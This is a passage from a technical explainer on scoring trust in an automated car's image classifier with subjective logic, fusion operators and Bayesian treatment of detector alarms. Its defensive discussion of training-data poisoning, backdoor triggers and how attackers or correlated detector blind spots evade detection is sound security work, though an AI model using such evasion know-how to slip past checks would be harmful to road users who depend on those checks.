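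For the road-sign classifier, a short list for Claim M, "the model was not tampered with", might look like this. The figures are again invented.

| Risk to Claim M | No control | With signature check | With data screening | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the model file after signing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone poisons the training data in a familiar way | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone poisons the training data in a new way | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
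| **Total risk** | **8** | **5** | **6** | **3** |

The signature check removes 3 points and the screening removes 2, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The design-time opinion is (0.33, 0.25, 0.42). If the car confirms both controls, the opinion becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0).

The choice of claim also affects the weights. Adversarial training on attack examples may help the classifier read a manipulated stop sign correctly, so it would deserve some weight for the claim "no attack determined this prediction". Its weight is zero for Claim I, "this input was not manipulated", because training the model does not change whether someone manipulated the sign.

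#### Measuring what a safeguard achieves

Developers can measure the benefit of adversarial training by attacking the original and retrained models, with the same limit on how much each attack may change an image, and comparing the success rates. They can test screening by planting poisoned images in a copy of the training data, screening it, training a model on what is left, and checking whether the trigger still works. Measuring only the share of poisoned images caught is not enough, because the ones that screening misses may still plant the backdoor.

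Software libraries such as Foolbox and IBM's ART supply ready-made attacks. Makris and colleagues caution that developers need considerable expertise to use them correctly, and that the attacks and defences usually require a lot of computation. There is no established rule for converting even a good measurement into a risk score. If adversarial training cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 30%, the risk score might fall from 4 to 3 or from 4 to 1. The measurement also applies only to the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows about the defence may do better.

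The benefit of a signature check is easier to establish. The check detects any change to the file, as long as the signing key is secure and the check actually runs. Specialists have studied the underlying cryptography for decades. Makris and colleagues, by contrast, describe defences for AI models as "overly specialised to specific attacks, not formally verified". They add that there is still no thorough analysis of how practical the attacks are, so even the ratings in the "no control" column are open to dispute.

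Signature checks rely on hashing, which computes a file's digital fingerprint. Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Trust* that hashing is hard to apply when access to the model is restricted. This is a problem for a customer who reaches a model only through a supplier's online service, but not for a car that stores the file itself. The customer could compare the running model's answers with the original's on inputs chosen to expose a difference, but how many alterations that would catch must again be estimated.

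#### Putting the doubt into the opinion

Suppose developers disagree about the screening. Some think it lowers familiar poisoning from 3 to 1, some say 2, and sceptics say it achieves nothing. With both controls confirmed, the three ratings give:

| Familiar poisoning after screening | Opinion about Claim M |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.50, 0) |

Belief ranges from 0.50 to 0.75, yet each opinion has zero uncertainty. An assessor can correct this by taking the lowest belief and the lowest disbelief among the plausible ratings and treating the rest as uncertainty, which gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). This step extends Hermann and colleagues' comparison of best and worst cases to the ratings themselves, though they do not propose it. If tests then rule out the sceptics' view, the uncertainty falls, as it should with better measurement, and the opinion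 becomes (0.67, 0.25, 0.08).

#### Safeguards the car cannot check

Hermann and colleagues assume that the design-time controls are in place and active. They recognise that the final opinion should be more uncertain because the car cannot verify this. They call for a way to quantify the added uncertainty but don't supply one. In their example, the assumption affects only the background to the five run-time controls. It is more serious for an AI model, because data screening and adversarial training both happen before deployment and leave nothing running for the car to inspect.

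A signed record from the developers would help. Makris and colleagues propose an AI Model Bill of Materials, a document that accompanies the model and lists its training data, the software it depends on, and the security assessments and hardening it has undergone. The issuer could update or revoke the document's credentials. They report no results for the proposal.

If the car had such a record, it could treat screening almost like a run-time control. Otherwise, the screening's share stays uncertain, and the opinion in the example is (0.58, 0.25, 0.17), before any allowance for doubt about the ratings. The record would be evidence that the screening took place, but the training data could still contain poison that the screening missed.

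### Scores based on failure analysis

Rutinowski and colleagues take a broader approach with their FRIES score, named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. They adapt failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people rate each possible failure for its likelihood, consequences and chance of detection.

A rater chooses one to three risks from a fixed list for each of the five aspects. The rater rates each risk from 0 to 10 on occurrence (O), significance (S) and detection (D), with higher numbers being better. The risk's score is the cube root of O × S × D. In one worked example, adversarial attacks get O = 7, S = 4 and D = 5, so the score is the cube root of 140, or 5.19. Rutinowski and colleagues take the cube root because the plain product, once rescaled, would bunch most results at the low end. They average the scores within each aspect,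 then take a weighted average over the aspects, which comes to 5.06 out of 10 in the example.

The score is easy to produce and covers harms that a trust opinion about tampering leaves out. But averaging lets good explainability make up for poor integrity, which makes no sense if the concern is an altered model file. As a safeguard for extreme cases, Rutinowski and colleagues say that a rating of 0 means nobody should trust the model at all. However, the algorithm they print sets only the affected aspect to 0, so with equal weights the model could still score 8 out of 10.

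The score also doesn't record how much the rater knows. A rater who doesn't know whether anyone tampered with a model must still choose three numbers, and a 5 from someone with no information looks the same as a 5 based on careful tests.

Ten machine-learning researchers tried the score on three datasets and three models. They gave DukeMTMC, a pedestrian dataset whose publishers withdrew it over privacy violations, an average of 3.12, but some gave it 0 and two gave it 5. Their safety ratings for YOLO, an object-detection model, covered nearly the whole scale. Participants said they found it hard to tell a significance of 4 from a significance of 5. The overlap between the ratings, which Rutinowski and colleagues emphasise, shows only that people apply the score in similar ways, and the ratings could still be wrong.

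Choosing the weights also requires judgement. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score*, an introduction for general readers, gives a model for selecting job applicants 6.24 out of 10 without stating the weights. Equal weights would give 6.14. *FederatedTrust* (2023) is a prototype for scoring models that many devices train together without pooling their data. Its developers concede that the scoring functions greatly affect the result and that good weights are hard to find, because favouring one aspect disadvantages another.

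### Coverage of an AI architecture

*Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* (Ekeh, 2026) starts from the system's architecture. An assessor uses the system's documentation to fill in a standard diagram, which includes the model, the systems that train and run it, the interface for inputs, and assets such as the training data. The assessor then checks which functional and security requirements the architecture meets, analyses the threats, adds controls against them, and checks again. The result is two percentages, one for functional coverage and one for security coverage.

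Ekeh applied the method to eight systems based on language models, including Mistral AI and Llama 3.3. All eight had security coverage below 40% at first and above 60% once the assessment included the additional controls. This rise is nearly automatic, because the assessor adds controls to address the gaps and then counts how many requirements the system meets. Ekeh does not report any attacks on the systems before or after the change, and describes the work as ongoing doctoral research.

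The diagram would still be useful for Hermann and colleagues' method. A risk list for an AI system can easily omit a component such as the training system, and a standard inventory makes this less likely. The percentages are harder to reuse because they come from public documentation, so a low score can mean either that safeguards are missing or that the developer has not described them publicly.

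## Turning alarms, scores and silence into evidence

After a car has confirmed that its image detectors are running, it still has to determine how strongly an alarm from one of them indicates manipulation. An alarm is evidence of manipulation only if the detector flags manipulated images more often than clean ones. If it flagged 90% of both, an alarm would provide no information. The assessor therefore needs the detection rate (the share of manipulated images that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean images that it flags).

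### The value of one alarm

Suppose a detector flags 90% of manipulated images and 5% of clean ones, and attackers have manipulated 1 image in 100. For 10,000 images, the expected counts are:

| | Manipulated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Silence** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, so the probability of manipulation after an alarm is about 15%. After silence it is 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%. Bayes' rule gives the figure for the alarm without the table:

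P(manipulated | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.154

The result is low because clean images outnumber manipulated ones 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. Testers who use equal numbers of manipulated and clean images will not notice this, because about 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct in their test.

The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and silence multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. These two factors describe the detector. The odds before the reading depend on how often attackers strike:

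| Manipulated images | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |

The error rates may also differ between the laboratory and the road. If rain doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%, the probability after an alarm falls from 15% to 8%. An attacker who knows the detector can lower the detection rate far below its tested value.

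### From test counts to an opinion

The calculation so far treats the error rates as known, but in practice they are estimated from tests and are therefore uncertain. Jøsang objects that ordinary probability hides this uncertainty. In his example of a medical test, the doctor instead has two conditional opinions about whether the patient is infected, one given a positive result and one given a negative result. Deduction then applies these opinions to the patient's actual result.

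For the image detector, the conditional opinions concern Claim I, "this input was not manipulated", given an alarm and given silence. Jøsang's subjective Bayes' theorem derives such opinions from opinions about the error rates. A simpler procedure needs only the ordinary rule:

1. Estimate the detection rate from the test counts, with W = 2 and the false-alarm rate of 0.05 as the base rate. This means assuming that an untested detector flags manipulated images no more often than clean ones.
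2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate P, the probability of Claim I given the output.
3. Choose the opinion that projects to P and leaves the most uncertainty. With a = 0.99 as the base rate of Claim I, silence gives d = 0 and u = (1 − P)/(1 − a), while an alarm gives b = 0 and u = P/a.

The third step keeps the rarity of attacks in the base rate, where a reader can see it. Belief and disbelief then contain only what the detector has added. If the false-alarm rate is known, because clean images are easy to collect, the results are:

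| Tests on manipulated images | Opinion (b, d, u) after silence | Opinion (b, d, u) after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 9 detected out of 10 | (0.74, 0, 0.26) | (0, 0.12, 0.88) |
| 900 detected out of 1,000 | (0.89, 0, 0.11) | (0, 0.15, 0.85) |

The detector with ten tests leaves more uncertainty after either output. Further testing would hardly reduce the 0.11 in the last row, because it comes from the one manipulated image in ten that the detector misses. The uncertainty after an alarm is high because most alarms are false.

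The evidence from an alarm also depends more on the base rate than the evidence from silence does. If attackers manipulated 1 image in 10 instead of 1 in 100, disbelief after an alarm would rise from 0.15 to 0.63, while uncertainty after silence would rise only from 0.11 to 0.12. An assessor who doesn't know how common attacks are can therefore score silence with more confidence than an alarm.

When the output is certain, deduction just means using the matching opinion. When it is uncertain, the car takes a weighted average of opinions, because Jøsang's deduction is a linear mapping. Suppose a report of silence arrives over a poorly protected link, and the car assigns 0.9 to "the detector was silent" and 0.1 to "unknown". In the best-tested case, the deduced opinion is 0.9 × (0.89, 0, 0.11) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1), or about (0.80, 0, 0.20).

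Scoring an alarm as full disbelief and silence as full belief, without using error rates, achieves little. *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic* (2017), a study of how vehicles can check each other's reported positions, explains why. If two detectors agree, combining them changes nothing, and if they disagree, the result is an even split between belief and disbelief.

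*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* counts the violation of a safety indicator as evidence against a specific claim rather than as added uncertainty. That makes sense when the indicator directly measures the claimed property. An alarm, however, is only a fallible sign of manipulation, so the disbelief it justifies depends on what share of alarms are false.

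### Graded scores

Many detectors produce a score, and the alarm is just a threshold that someone has set. The threshold discards information. Suppose the detector above scores images from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.5. Testers could record how often each range of scores occurs:

| Score | Share of manipulated images | Share of clean images | Probability of manipulation at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
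| 0.9 or more | 60% | 1% | 38% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30% | 4% | 7% |
| Below 0.5 | 10% | 95% | 0.1% |

The 15% figure for an alarm was an average over two quite different situations. A score of 0.95 falls in a range where the probability of manipulation is 38%, not 95%. A finer table has fewer test images in each range, so its shares are less certain.

Assessors often lack the tests to fill in such a table. 5GAA notes in its 2025 framework that evidence collected while a vehicle is running often consists of probabilities or confidence levels, and offers two alternatives to the usual formula with W. In the first, the assessor fixes u beforehand and divides the rest between b and d. With u = 0.2 and three favourable readings out of four, a proportional division gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). In the second, some of the evidence counts towards uncertainty. If six frames look clean, one looks suspicious and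 three are too blurred to judge, dividing each count by the total gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

These conversions are convenient, but they stop uncertainty from falling as evidence accumulates. Sixty clean frames, ten suspicious ones and thirty blurred ones would again give (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). A single clean frame would give (1, 0, 0), which is far too certain for one reading from a fallible detector. 5GAA also suggests a function, perhaps linear or exponential, to set how much belief each piece of evidence adds. The function's shape is a guess unless someone tunes it on labelled attacks.

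### Repeated alarms

A camera sees the same sign in many frames. If the detector flags several frames in a row, multiplying the odds by 18 for each alarm would put the probability of manipulation at 15% after the first, 77% after the second and 98% after the third.

The multiplication is valid only if the detector's errors in different frames are independent, but a smear of dirt that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Testers can allow for this by measuring how often a second alarm follows a first. If a second alarm follows for 95% of manipulated signs and 80% of clean ones, it multiplies the odds of manipulation by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability from 15% to 18%.

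*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) uses a rougher correction for vehicles that repeatedly cooperate with the same partners. It splits each vehicle's evidence into a dependent share λ and an independent share 1 − λ, then averages the dependent parts and adds up the independent ones. For ten alarms from ten frames with λ = 0.9, this gives 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 observations instead of 10. The correction is simple, but someone has to estimate λ, which will differ between a parked car and a moving one.

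### Silence, missing reports and old evidence

"Checked and found nothing" and "did not check" can look the same on a dashboard. When the well-tested detector runs and raises no alarm, the resulting opinion is (0.89, 0, 0.11). If no report arrives, the car has no information about whether there would have been an alarm, and deduction returns (0, 0, 1). The projected probabilities, 0.999 and 0.99, barely show the difference.

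If a detector sends a message only when it finds something, the car can't tell a clean image from a failed detector. The detector has to send a result for every image, including the clean ones, and each result has to identify its image. The car also needs a deadline after which it treats a result as missing. 5GAA's framework recalculates an opinion whenever a source disappears or its evidence changes. Without that step, a car might keep using the last clean result after the detector has crashed.

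A missing report may be evidence of manipulation if attackers can block reports. Suppose 1% of images are manipulated, and reports go missing for 20% of manipulated images and 0.1% of clean ones. An image with a missing report then has a 67% probability of being manipulated, far higher than an image that raises an alarm. Few operators will know these rates, and an attacker can change them. Leaving the opinion at (0, 0, 1) is therefore reasonable only where reports are hard to block.

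Test results for a detector stay useful longer than a reading for one image, but they lose value as the camera wears or new attacks appear. To account for this ageing, Müller and colleagues multiply belief and disbelief by the probability that the evidence is still valid and move the rest to uncertainty. They apply this to trust in a source and separately treat the ageing of the data it sends.

The formula discounts old evidence heavily. For a detector that flagged 900 of 1,000 manipulated images, the opinion about its detection rate is (0.898, 0.100, 0.002). With a validity of 0.95 per month, this becomes (0.853, 0.095, 0.052) after one month, which is as uncertain as an opinion based on only about 37 observations. That discount is right if there is a 5% chance that something, such as a new kind of attack, has made all the old tests irrelevant. If the evidence only wears out gradually, it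 makes more sense to multiply the counts by 0.95, which leaves 950 observations and an uncertainty of still about 0.002.

### Which claim a reading bears on

An alarm counts against the image but also shows that the detector is running, so the assessor should hold separate opinions about the image and the detector. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2025) do this for whole driving systems in *Functionality Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems using Subjective Networks*. Their monitoring modules produce opinions about components such as localisation, and a separate opinion records how far to trust each module. They tried the framework on data from their own vehicle.

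For the image detector, evidence that it works justifies using its tested error rates, and an alarm then counts fully against Claim I.

A series of readings can reveal a fault that no single reading would. A working detector with a 5% false-alarm rate should occasionally flag clean images. The probability that it stays silent for 200 unrelated clean signs is less than 1 in 25,000. Each silence alone supports Claim I, but such a long run suggests that the detector is stuck, so the car should reverse any increase in trust based on the earlier silences. A sudden rise in alarms is harder to interpret because fog, a fault or a wave of attacks could cause it.

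In the road-sign example, the readings bear on the claims as follows:

| Reading | Claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Image detector raises an alarm | I, for this image | Adds disbelief |
| Image detector checks the image and stays silent | I, for this image | Adds belief |
| Image detector sends no report | I, for this image | Leaves the uncertainty, unless attackers can block reports |
| Signature matches | M | Adds belief that nobody altered the file after signing |
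| Signature does not match | M | Adds strong disbelief, though a failed update can also cause it |
| Screening rejects training examples | M | Depends on what the screening missed |

The last row is the least obvious. Suppose screening is known to catch 90% of poisoned examples and finds 90. Developers can remove those, but should expect about 10 more in the data. If the screening works, finding none would have given them more reason to trust the model. The number of rejections alone is a poor guide to how much data is poisoned, because screening with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject 5,000 of 100,000 clean examples. Someone has to inspect a sample of the rejected examples to estimate how many were really poisoned.

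### Consistency checks between vehicles

Vehicles often have no tested detector for false messages, so they check whether several sources agree. In Müller and colleagues' scheme, each successful cooperation adds one favourable observation for every vehicle that took part. If reports conflict, a central broker groups the opinions into clusters and uses the largest cluster as the reference. A majority of little-trusted vehicles can therefore overrule one with a high reputation. A vehicle the broker finds was right gets a larger bonus, and the broker can exclude one that misbehaves.

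Similar checks work within one vehicle. *Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Source-Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems Using Subjective Logic* (2025) compares position estimates from the car's own motion, a map it builds while driving, and satellites. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) combines clues about the reliability of data from roadside units, using an averaging rule for clues that depend on each other.

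A consistency check assumes that most nearby sources are right, so it doesn't need the error rates. Müller and colleagues state this assumption and rely on it less by adding hidden observers, which are trusted participants that listen without sending. They designed the scheme mainly for faults rather than sophisticated attacks. The assumption is weaker for AI detectors that share training data, because they can all miss the same manipulated image and so agree on the wrong answer.

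### The traffic-light study

Hermann, Trkulja, Wachter and colleagues tested conversions for several kinds of output together in *Quantification Methods for Trust in Cooperative Driving* (2025). According to the abstract on a researcher's web page, Ulm University's *Artur Hermann*, they propose methods for five kinds of evidence:

- security reports;
- reports from detectors of misbehaving vehicles;
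- alerts from intrusion detection systems;
- scores for the likely spoofing, or faking, of satellite positions;
- reports on system integrity.

The list includes both the presence of countermeasures and their outputs. A system integrity report resembles the signature check on the model file, and a spoofing score resembles the score for a manipulated image. The same conversion is unlikely to suit both, since an integrity report is normally a pass or a fail and a spoofing score is graded.

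The simulated test used a smart traffic light that relies on data from vehicles. With the proposed methods, the trust assessment detected attacks with over 96% accuracy, and 42% more traffic passed through the intersection while safety and security were maintained. The abstract gives no baseline for the 42%. If the baseline was a light that ignores vehicle data, the gain shows the value of using such data safely, but only a comparison with other conversions would show that these are better.

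The accuracy figure is also hard to judge without the share of attacks in the simulation. The road-sign detector classifies 95% of images correctly, although 85% of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of images correctly.

The F1 score is a better measure when attacks are rare, because it combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. It is only 0.26 for the road-sign detector and 0 for the detector that never raises an alarm. A November 2025 study by Hermann and colleagues, listed by Ulm University, converts a misbehaviour detector's output into an opinion and reports an F1 score over 13% higher than other detectors achieve. The detector with this conversion also had optimised settings, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the conversion.

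## Combining evidence from several countermeasures

After scoring each countermeasure, an assessor still needs a single opinion about the target claim. The most important choice is whether to fuse the opinions or conjoin them. In *Belief Calculus*, Jøsang explains that fusion applies when two observers hold opinions about the same claim, and conjunction when one observer holds opinions about two different claims. The two calculations are easy to confuse because they look alike.

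Suppose the car's opinion about Claim M, "the model was not tampered with", is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and its opinion about Claim I, "this input was not manipulated", is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Both have a base rate of 0.5. The target claim is that M and I both hold, so it calls for conjunction. With the subscript 1 for M and 2 for I, the formulas are:

b = b₁b₂ + [(1 − a₁)a₂b₁u₂ + a₁(1 − a₂)u₁b₂] / (1 − a₁a₂)

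d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

u = u₁u₂ + [(1 − a₂)b₁u₂ + (1 − a₁)u₁b₂] / (1 − a₁a₂)

a = a₁a₂

The result is about (0.637, 0.19, 0.173) with a base rate of 0.25. Its projected probability is 0.68, the product of the two separate projected probabilities, 0.85 and 0.80.

Cumulative fusion, the most common fusion operator, would give (0.821, 0.107, 0.071) and a projected probability of 0.86. That can't be right, because two claims can't both hold with a higher probability than either has alone. The error is worse when only one claim is probably false. If the opinion on M is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the image is almost certainly manipulated, so that the opinion on I is (0, 0.9, 0.1), conjunction gives a probability of 0.05 and fusion gives 0.50.

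Fusion can also be wrong for two countermeasures that appear to concern the same claim. The signature check and the data screening both provide evidence about M, but the first supports "nobody altered the file" and the second supports "nobody poisoned the training data". Suppose the opinions on these two claims are (0.95, 0, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with base rates of 0.5. Fusing them lets the matching signature make up for poor screening and gives M a probability of 0.93, whereas conjoining them gives 0.54. The risk-based scoring of Hermann and colleagues avoids this mistake because it rates every control against one list of risks.

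### What conjunction assumes

The conjunction formula requires the claims to be independent, which is doubtful for M and I. A backdoor attack needs both a poisoned model and an image that contains the trigger, so the two claims tend to fail together. This makes the probability that both hold higher than the formula gives. If attackers instead choose one route or the other, the probability is lower. Given 0.85 for M and 0.80 for I, the probability that both hold must be between 0.65 and 0.80, however the claims depend on each other. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false. This limit becomes less useful as the number of claims grows. For ten claims at 0.95 each, it is 0.50, while the product is 0.60.

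Combining claims by conjunction also multiplies their base rates. Ten claims with a base rate of 0.5 each have a joint base rate of about 0.001, so an assessor who splits a claim into finer parts lowers the result wherever evidence is missing. To split M into two equally likely parts and keep its base rate at 0.5, the assessor has to give each part a base rate of about 0.71.

The spread of the result is only approximate, because the product of two Beta-distributed quantities doesn't generally follow a Beta distribution. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* points out that subjective logic has no formal bound on the error, and gives the exact variance of the product. For M and I, the exact standard deviation is 0.120, compared with 0.132 for the conjoined opinion, so the approximation slightly overstates the spread in this example.

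### Five fusion operators

Several opinions about one claim can be fused in different ways, depending on how the sources are related. van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, set out five main operators. For two opinions with the same base rate, four of them have short formulas:

| Operator | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) | u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) |
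| Averaging | (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂) | 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂) |
| Weighted | [b₁(1 − u₁)u₂ + b₂(1 − u₂)u₁] / (u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂) | (2 − u₁ − u₂)u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂) |
| Belief constraint | (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K) | u₁u₂ / (1 − K) |

K is the conflict, b₁d₂ + d₁b₂. Disbelief follows from the belief formula with d in place of b.

Cumulative fusion adds up the observations behind the opinions. It assumes that the sources observed independently, for example by watching the same process in separate periods, as in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007). It suits results from two laboratories that test the same image detector on different sets of images.

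Averaging fusion takes the mean of the observations instead, so it suits sources that share their evidence. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) gives the example of a jury. Jurors all hear the same evidence in court, so adding more of them doesn't make the verdict more certain. The same applies to two engineers who review the same screening log.

Weighted fusion also assumes shared evidence, but it weights each source by 1 − u. It is useful for a panel of specialists, most of whom know little about the case. If a reviewer abstains with (0, 0, 1), weighted fusion gives that opinion no weight, whereas averaging fusion lets it dilute the other reviewers' evidence.

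Belief constraint fusion is Dempster's rule with base rates added, so it makes sense only if every source is reliable and can rule something out.

Consensus and compromise fusion has no short formula. For two opinions about a yes/no claim, it works in three steps:

1. Keep the belief and disbelief that both sources share, which are the smaller of the two beliefs and the smaller of the two disbeliefs.
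2. Multiply each source's leftover belief and disbelief by the other source's uncertainty. Where one source's leftover belief meets the other's leftover disbelief, count the product as uncertainty.
3. Scale the amounts from the second step so that, with the shared amounts and u₁u₂, everything adds up to 1.

This operator suits experts who give different answers, such as doctors with different specialisms. The fused opinion can then support the claim that one of the causes they suggest is correct, without specifying which.

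Van der Heijden and colleagues apply all five to the same three opinions, (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), with a base rate of 0.5:

| Operator | Fused opinion | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | (0.651, 0.209, 0.140) | 0.721 |
| Averaging | (0.509, 0.164, 0.327) | 0.673 |
| Weighted | (0.562, 0.146, 0.292) | 0.708 |
| Belief constraint | (0.738, 0.184, 0.078) | 0.777 |
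| Consensus and compromise | (0.629, 0.182, 0.189) | 0.723 |

The uncertainty varies by a factor of four, and a threshold of 0.7 would reject the averaged opinion and accept the others. An assessor therefore has to choose the operator based on how the sources are related, before seeing the results.

The order of fusion can also change the result. If a program averages the first two opinions and then averages the result with the third, the third source gets half the weight and belief is 0.576 instead of 0.509. Van der Heijden and colleagues provide formulas that fuse all the sources at once, which are necessary if a car's reports arrive one after another.

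### Counting evidence twice

Averaging fusion leaves the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) unchanged when it is combined with a copy of itself. Cumulative fusion turns it into about (0.842, 0.105, 0.053), because it treats 18 observations as 36. Cumulatively fusing ten copies would give (0.879, 0.110, 0.011), reducing the uncertainty by almost nine tenths without any new evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability rises only from 0.85 to 0.88, so an operator who looks at that figure alone may not notice the drop in uncertainty.

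Two reports can have a common source that neither mentions. In his tutorial, Jøsang warns about this with an example in which A gets advice from B and C, which appear to be independent but are both passing on what they heard from D. Fusing their advice counts D's opinion twice. The correct calculation first combines A's trust in D through B and C, then applies the result to D's opinion once.

The AI equivalent would be two suppliers that vouch for a detector based on the same laboratory test. An assessor who gets only the finished opinions cannot find the overlap, so each opinion should come with a record of the tests and datasets it is based on. If that record is missing, averaging fusion is the safer choice.

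### Two detectors and one image

If 1 image in 100 is manipulated, an image flagged by the detector described earlier has a 15% probability of being manipulated. A second alarm from an independent detector with the same error rates should raise that probability to 77%.

Cumulative fusion of the two alarm opinions gives only a 26% probability of manipulation, because it treats each opinion as a sample of observations and adds the samples. The first alarm raised the odds of manipulation from 1/99 to 18/99, so the second adds 17/99, for a total of 35/99. Adding is correct when both samples measure the same rate, such as a detection rate. But Claim I is a single fact about one image, so each independent clue should multiply the odds.

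Van der Heijden and colleagues offer a version of cumulative fusion for one-off facts. The assessor adds up the evidence from every source and waits until a decision is due to convert the total into the opinion with the most uncertainty. Converting earlier would give too much weight to whichever source came last. This corrects the balance between sources, but it still adds their evidence together, so two alarms would not reach 77%.

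When the detectors' error rates are known, it is better to apply Bayes' rule to their joint output and convert the result into an opinion once. With the base rate of 0.99, two alarms then give the opinion (0, 0.76, 0.24). This method requires the detectors' joint error rates, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates alone.

### Shared weaknesses

If each of two detectors misses 10% of manipulated images and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. Detectors that share training data or a design often fail on the same images. The correlation ρ between their misses measures this. When both have a miss rate of q, the probability that both miss an image is:

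P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The table shows the effect on the opinion about an image that passes without an alarm, assuming that false alarms are independent:

| Detectors that stay silent | Manipulated images missed | Opinion about Claim I |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | (0.89, 0, 0.11) |
| Two, with misses correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | (0.94, 0, 0.06) |
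| Two, with independent misses | 1% | (0.99, 0, 0.01) |

To estimate the correlation, testers run both detectors on the same manipulated images and count the outcomes. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, both miss 55, only the first misses 45, only the second misses 45, and both flag 855. The correlation is the phi coefficient of this table:

ρ = (55 × 855 − 45 × 45) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 0.5

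The products under the root come from each detector's totals of 100 missed images and 900 flagged images. Testers should repeat the exercise with clean images, because shared false alarms weaken the evidence from two alarms. If false alarms also correlate at 0.5, the probability of manipulation after two alarms is 25% instead of 77%.

A small test can't reliably show whether the detectors' misses are independent. Among 100 manipulated images, the expected number of joint misses is one if the detectors are independent and five or six if their misses correlate at 0.5. But independent detectors would still produce three or more joint misses about 8% of the time. With 1,000 images, the expected numbers are 10 and 55, which are easy to tell apart. If nobody has tested the detectors together, a cautious assessor can assume that the second detector catches nothing the better one misses, so the pair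 misses as many images as the better detector does alone.

The overall rate of joint misses may also not show why detectors miss the same attacks. Suppose nine tenths of the test set are familiar attacks and the rest are a newer kind. Each detector misses 3% of the familiar attacks and 73% of the newer ones, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, both detectors miss 5.4% of all attacks, close to the 5.5% above. An attacker who used only the newer kind would get past both detectors 53% of the time. Testers therefore need to report joint misses separately for each kind of attack.

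Once the detectors have produced one opinion about the image, the car can conjoin it with its opinion about the model. In this example, the opinion on Claim I, about the image, is (0.94, 0, 0.06) with a base rate of 0.99. The opinion on Claim M, about the model, is (0.67, 0.25, 0.08) with a base rate of 0.5, and comes from the earlier risk assessment after tests had narrowed the ratings. The resulting opinion on the target claim is (0.67, 0.25, 0.08), with a projected probability of 0.71. A third image detector could raise this probability by less than 0.001, because nearly all the doubt concerns the model.

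### Sources that disagree

Suppose one image detector gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Claim I and another gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Cumulative fusion returns (0.47, 0.47, 0.05), which looks like ample evidence for a probability of one half. Consensus and compromise fusion returns (0.19, 0.19, 0.62), which describes the situation better, since at least one detector is probably wrong and the car has no way to determine which.

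Jøsang and colleagues propose trust revision, in which the disagreement itself lowers trust in the sources. The method starts by discounting each opinion: it multiplies belief and disbelief by the projected probability that the source is trustworthy and moves the rest to uncertainty. It then calculates the degree of conflict between the discounted opinions:

DC = |P₁ − P₂| × (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂)

The last two factors reduce the conflict when either opinion is uncertain. The first source takes a share u₁ / (u₁ + u₂) of the blame, and the second takes the rest, so the less certain source loses more. Trust in each source falls as follows, where s is its share:

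- the belief and uncertainty in the trust opinion shrink by the factor 1 − s × DC;
- whatever they lose goes to disbelief.

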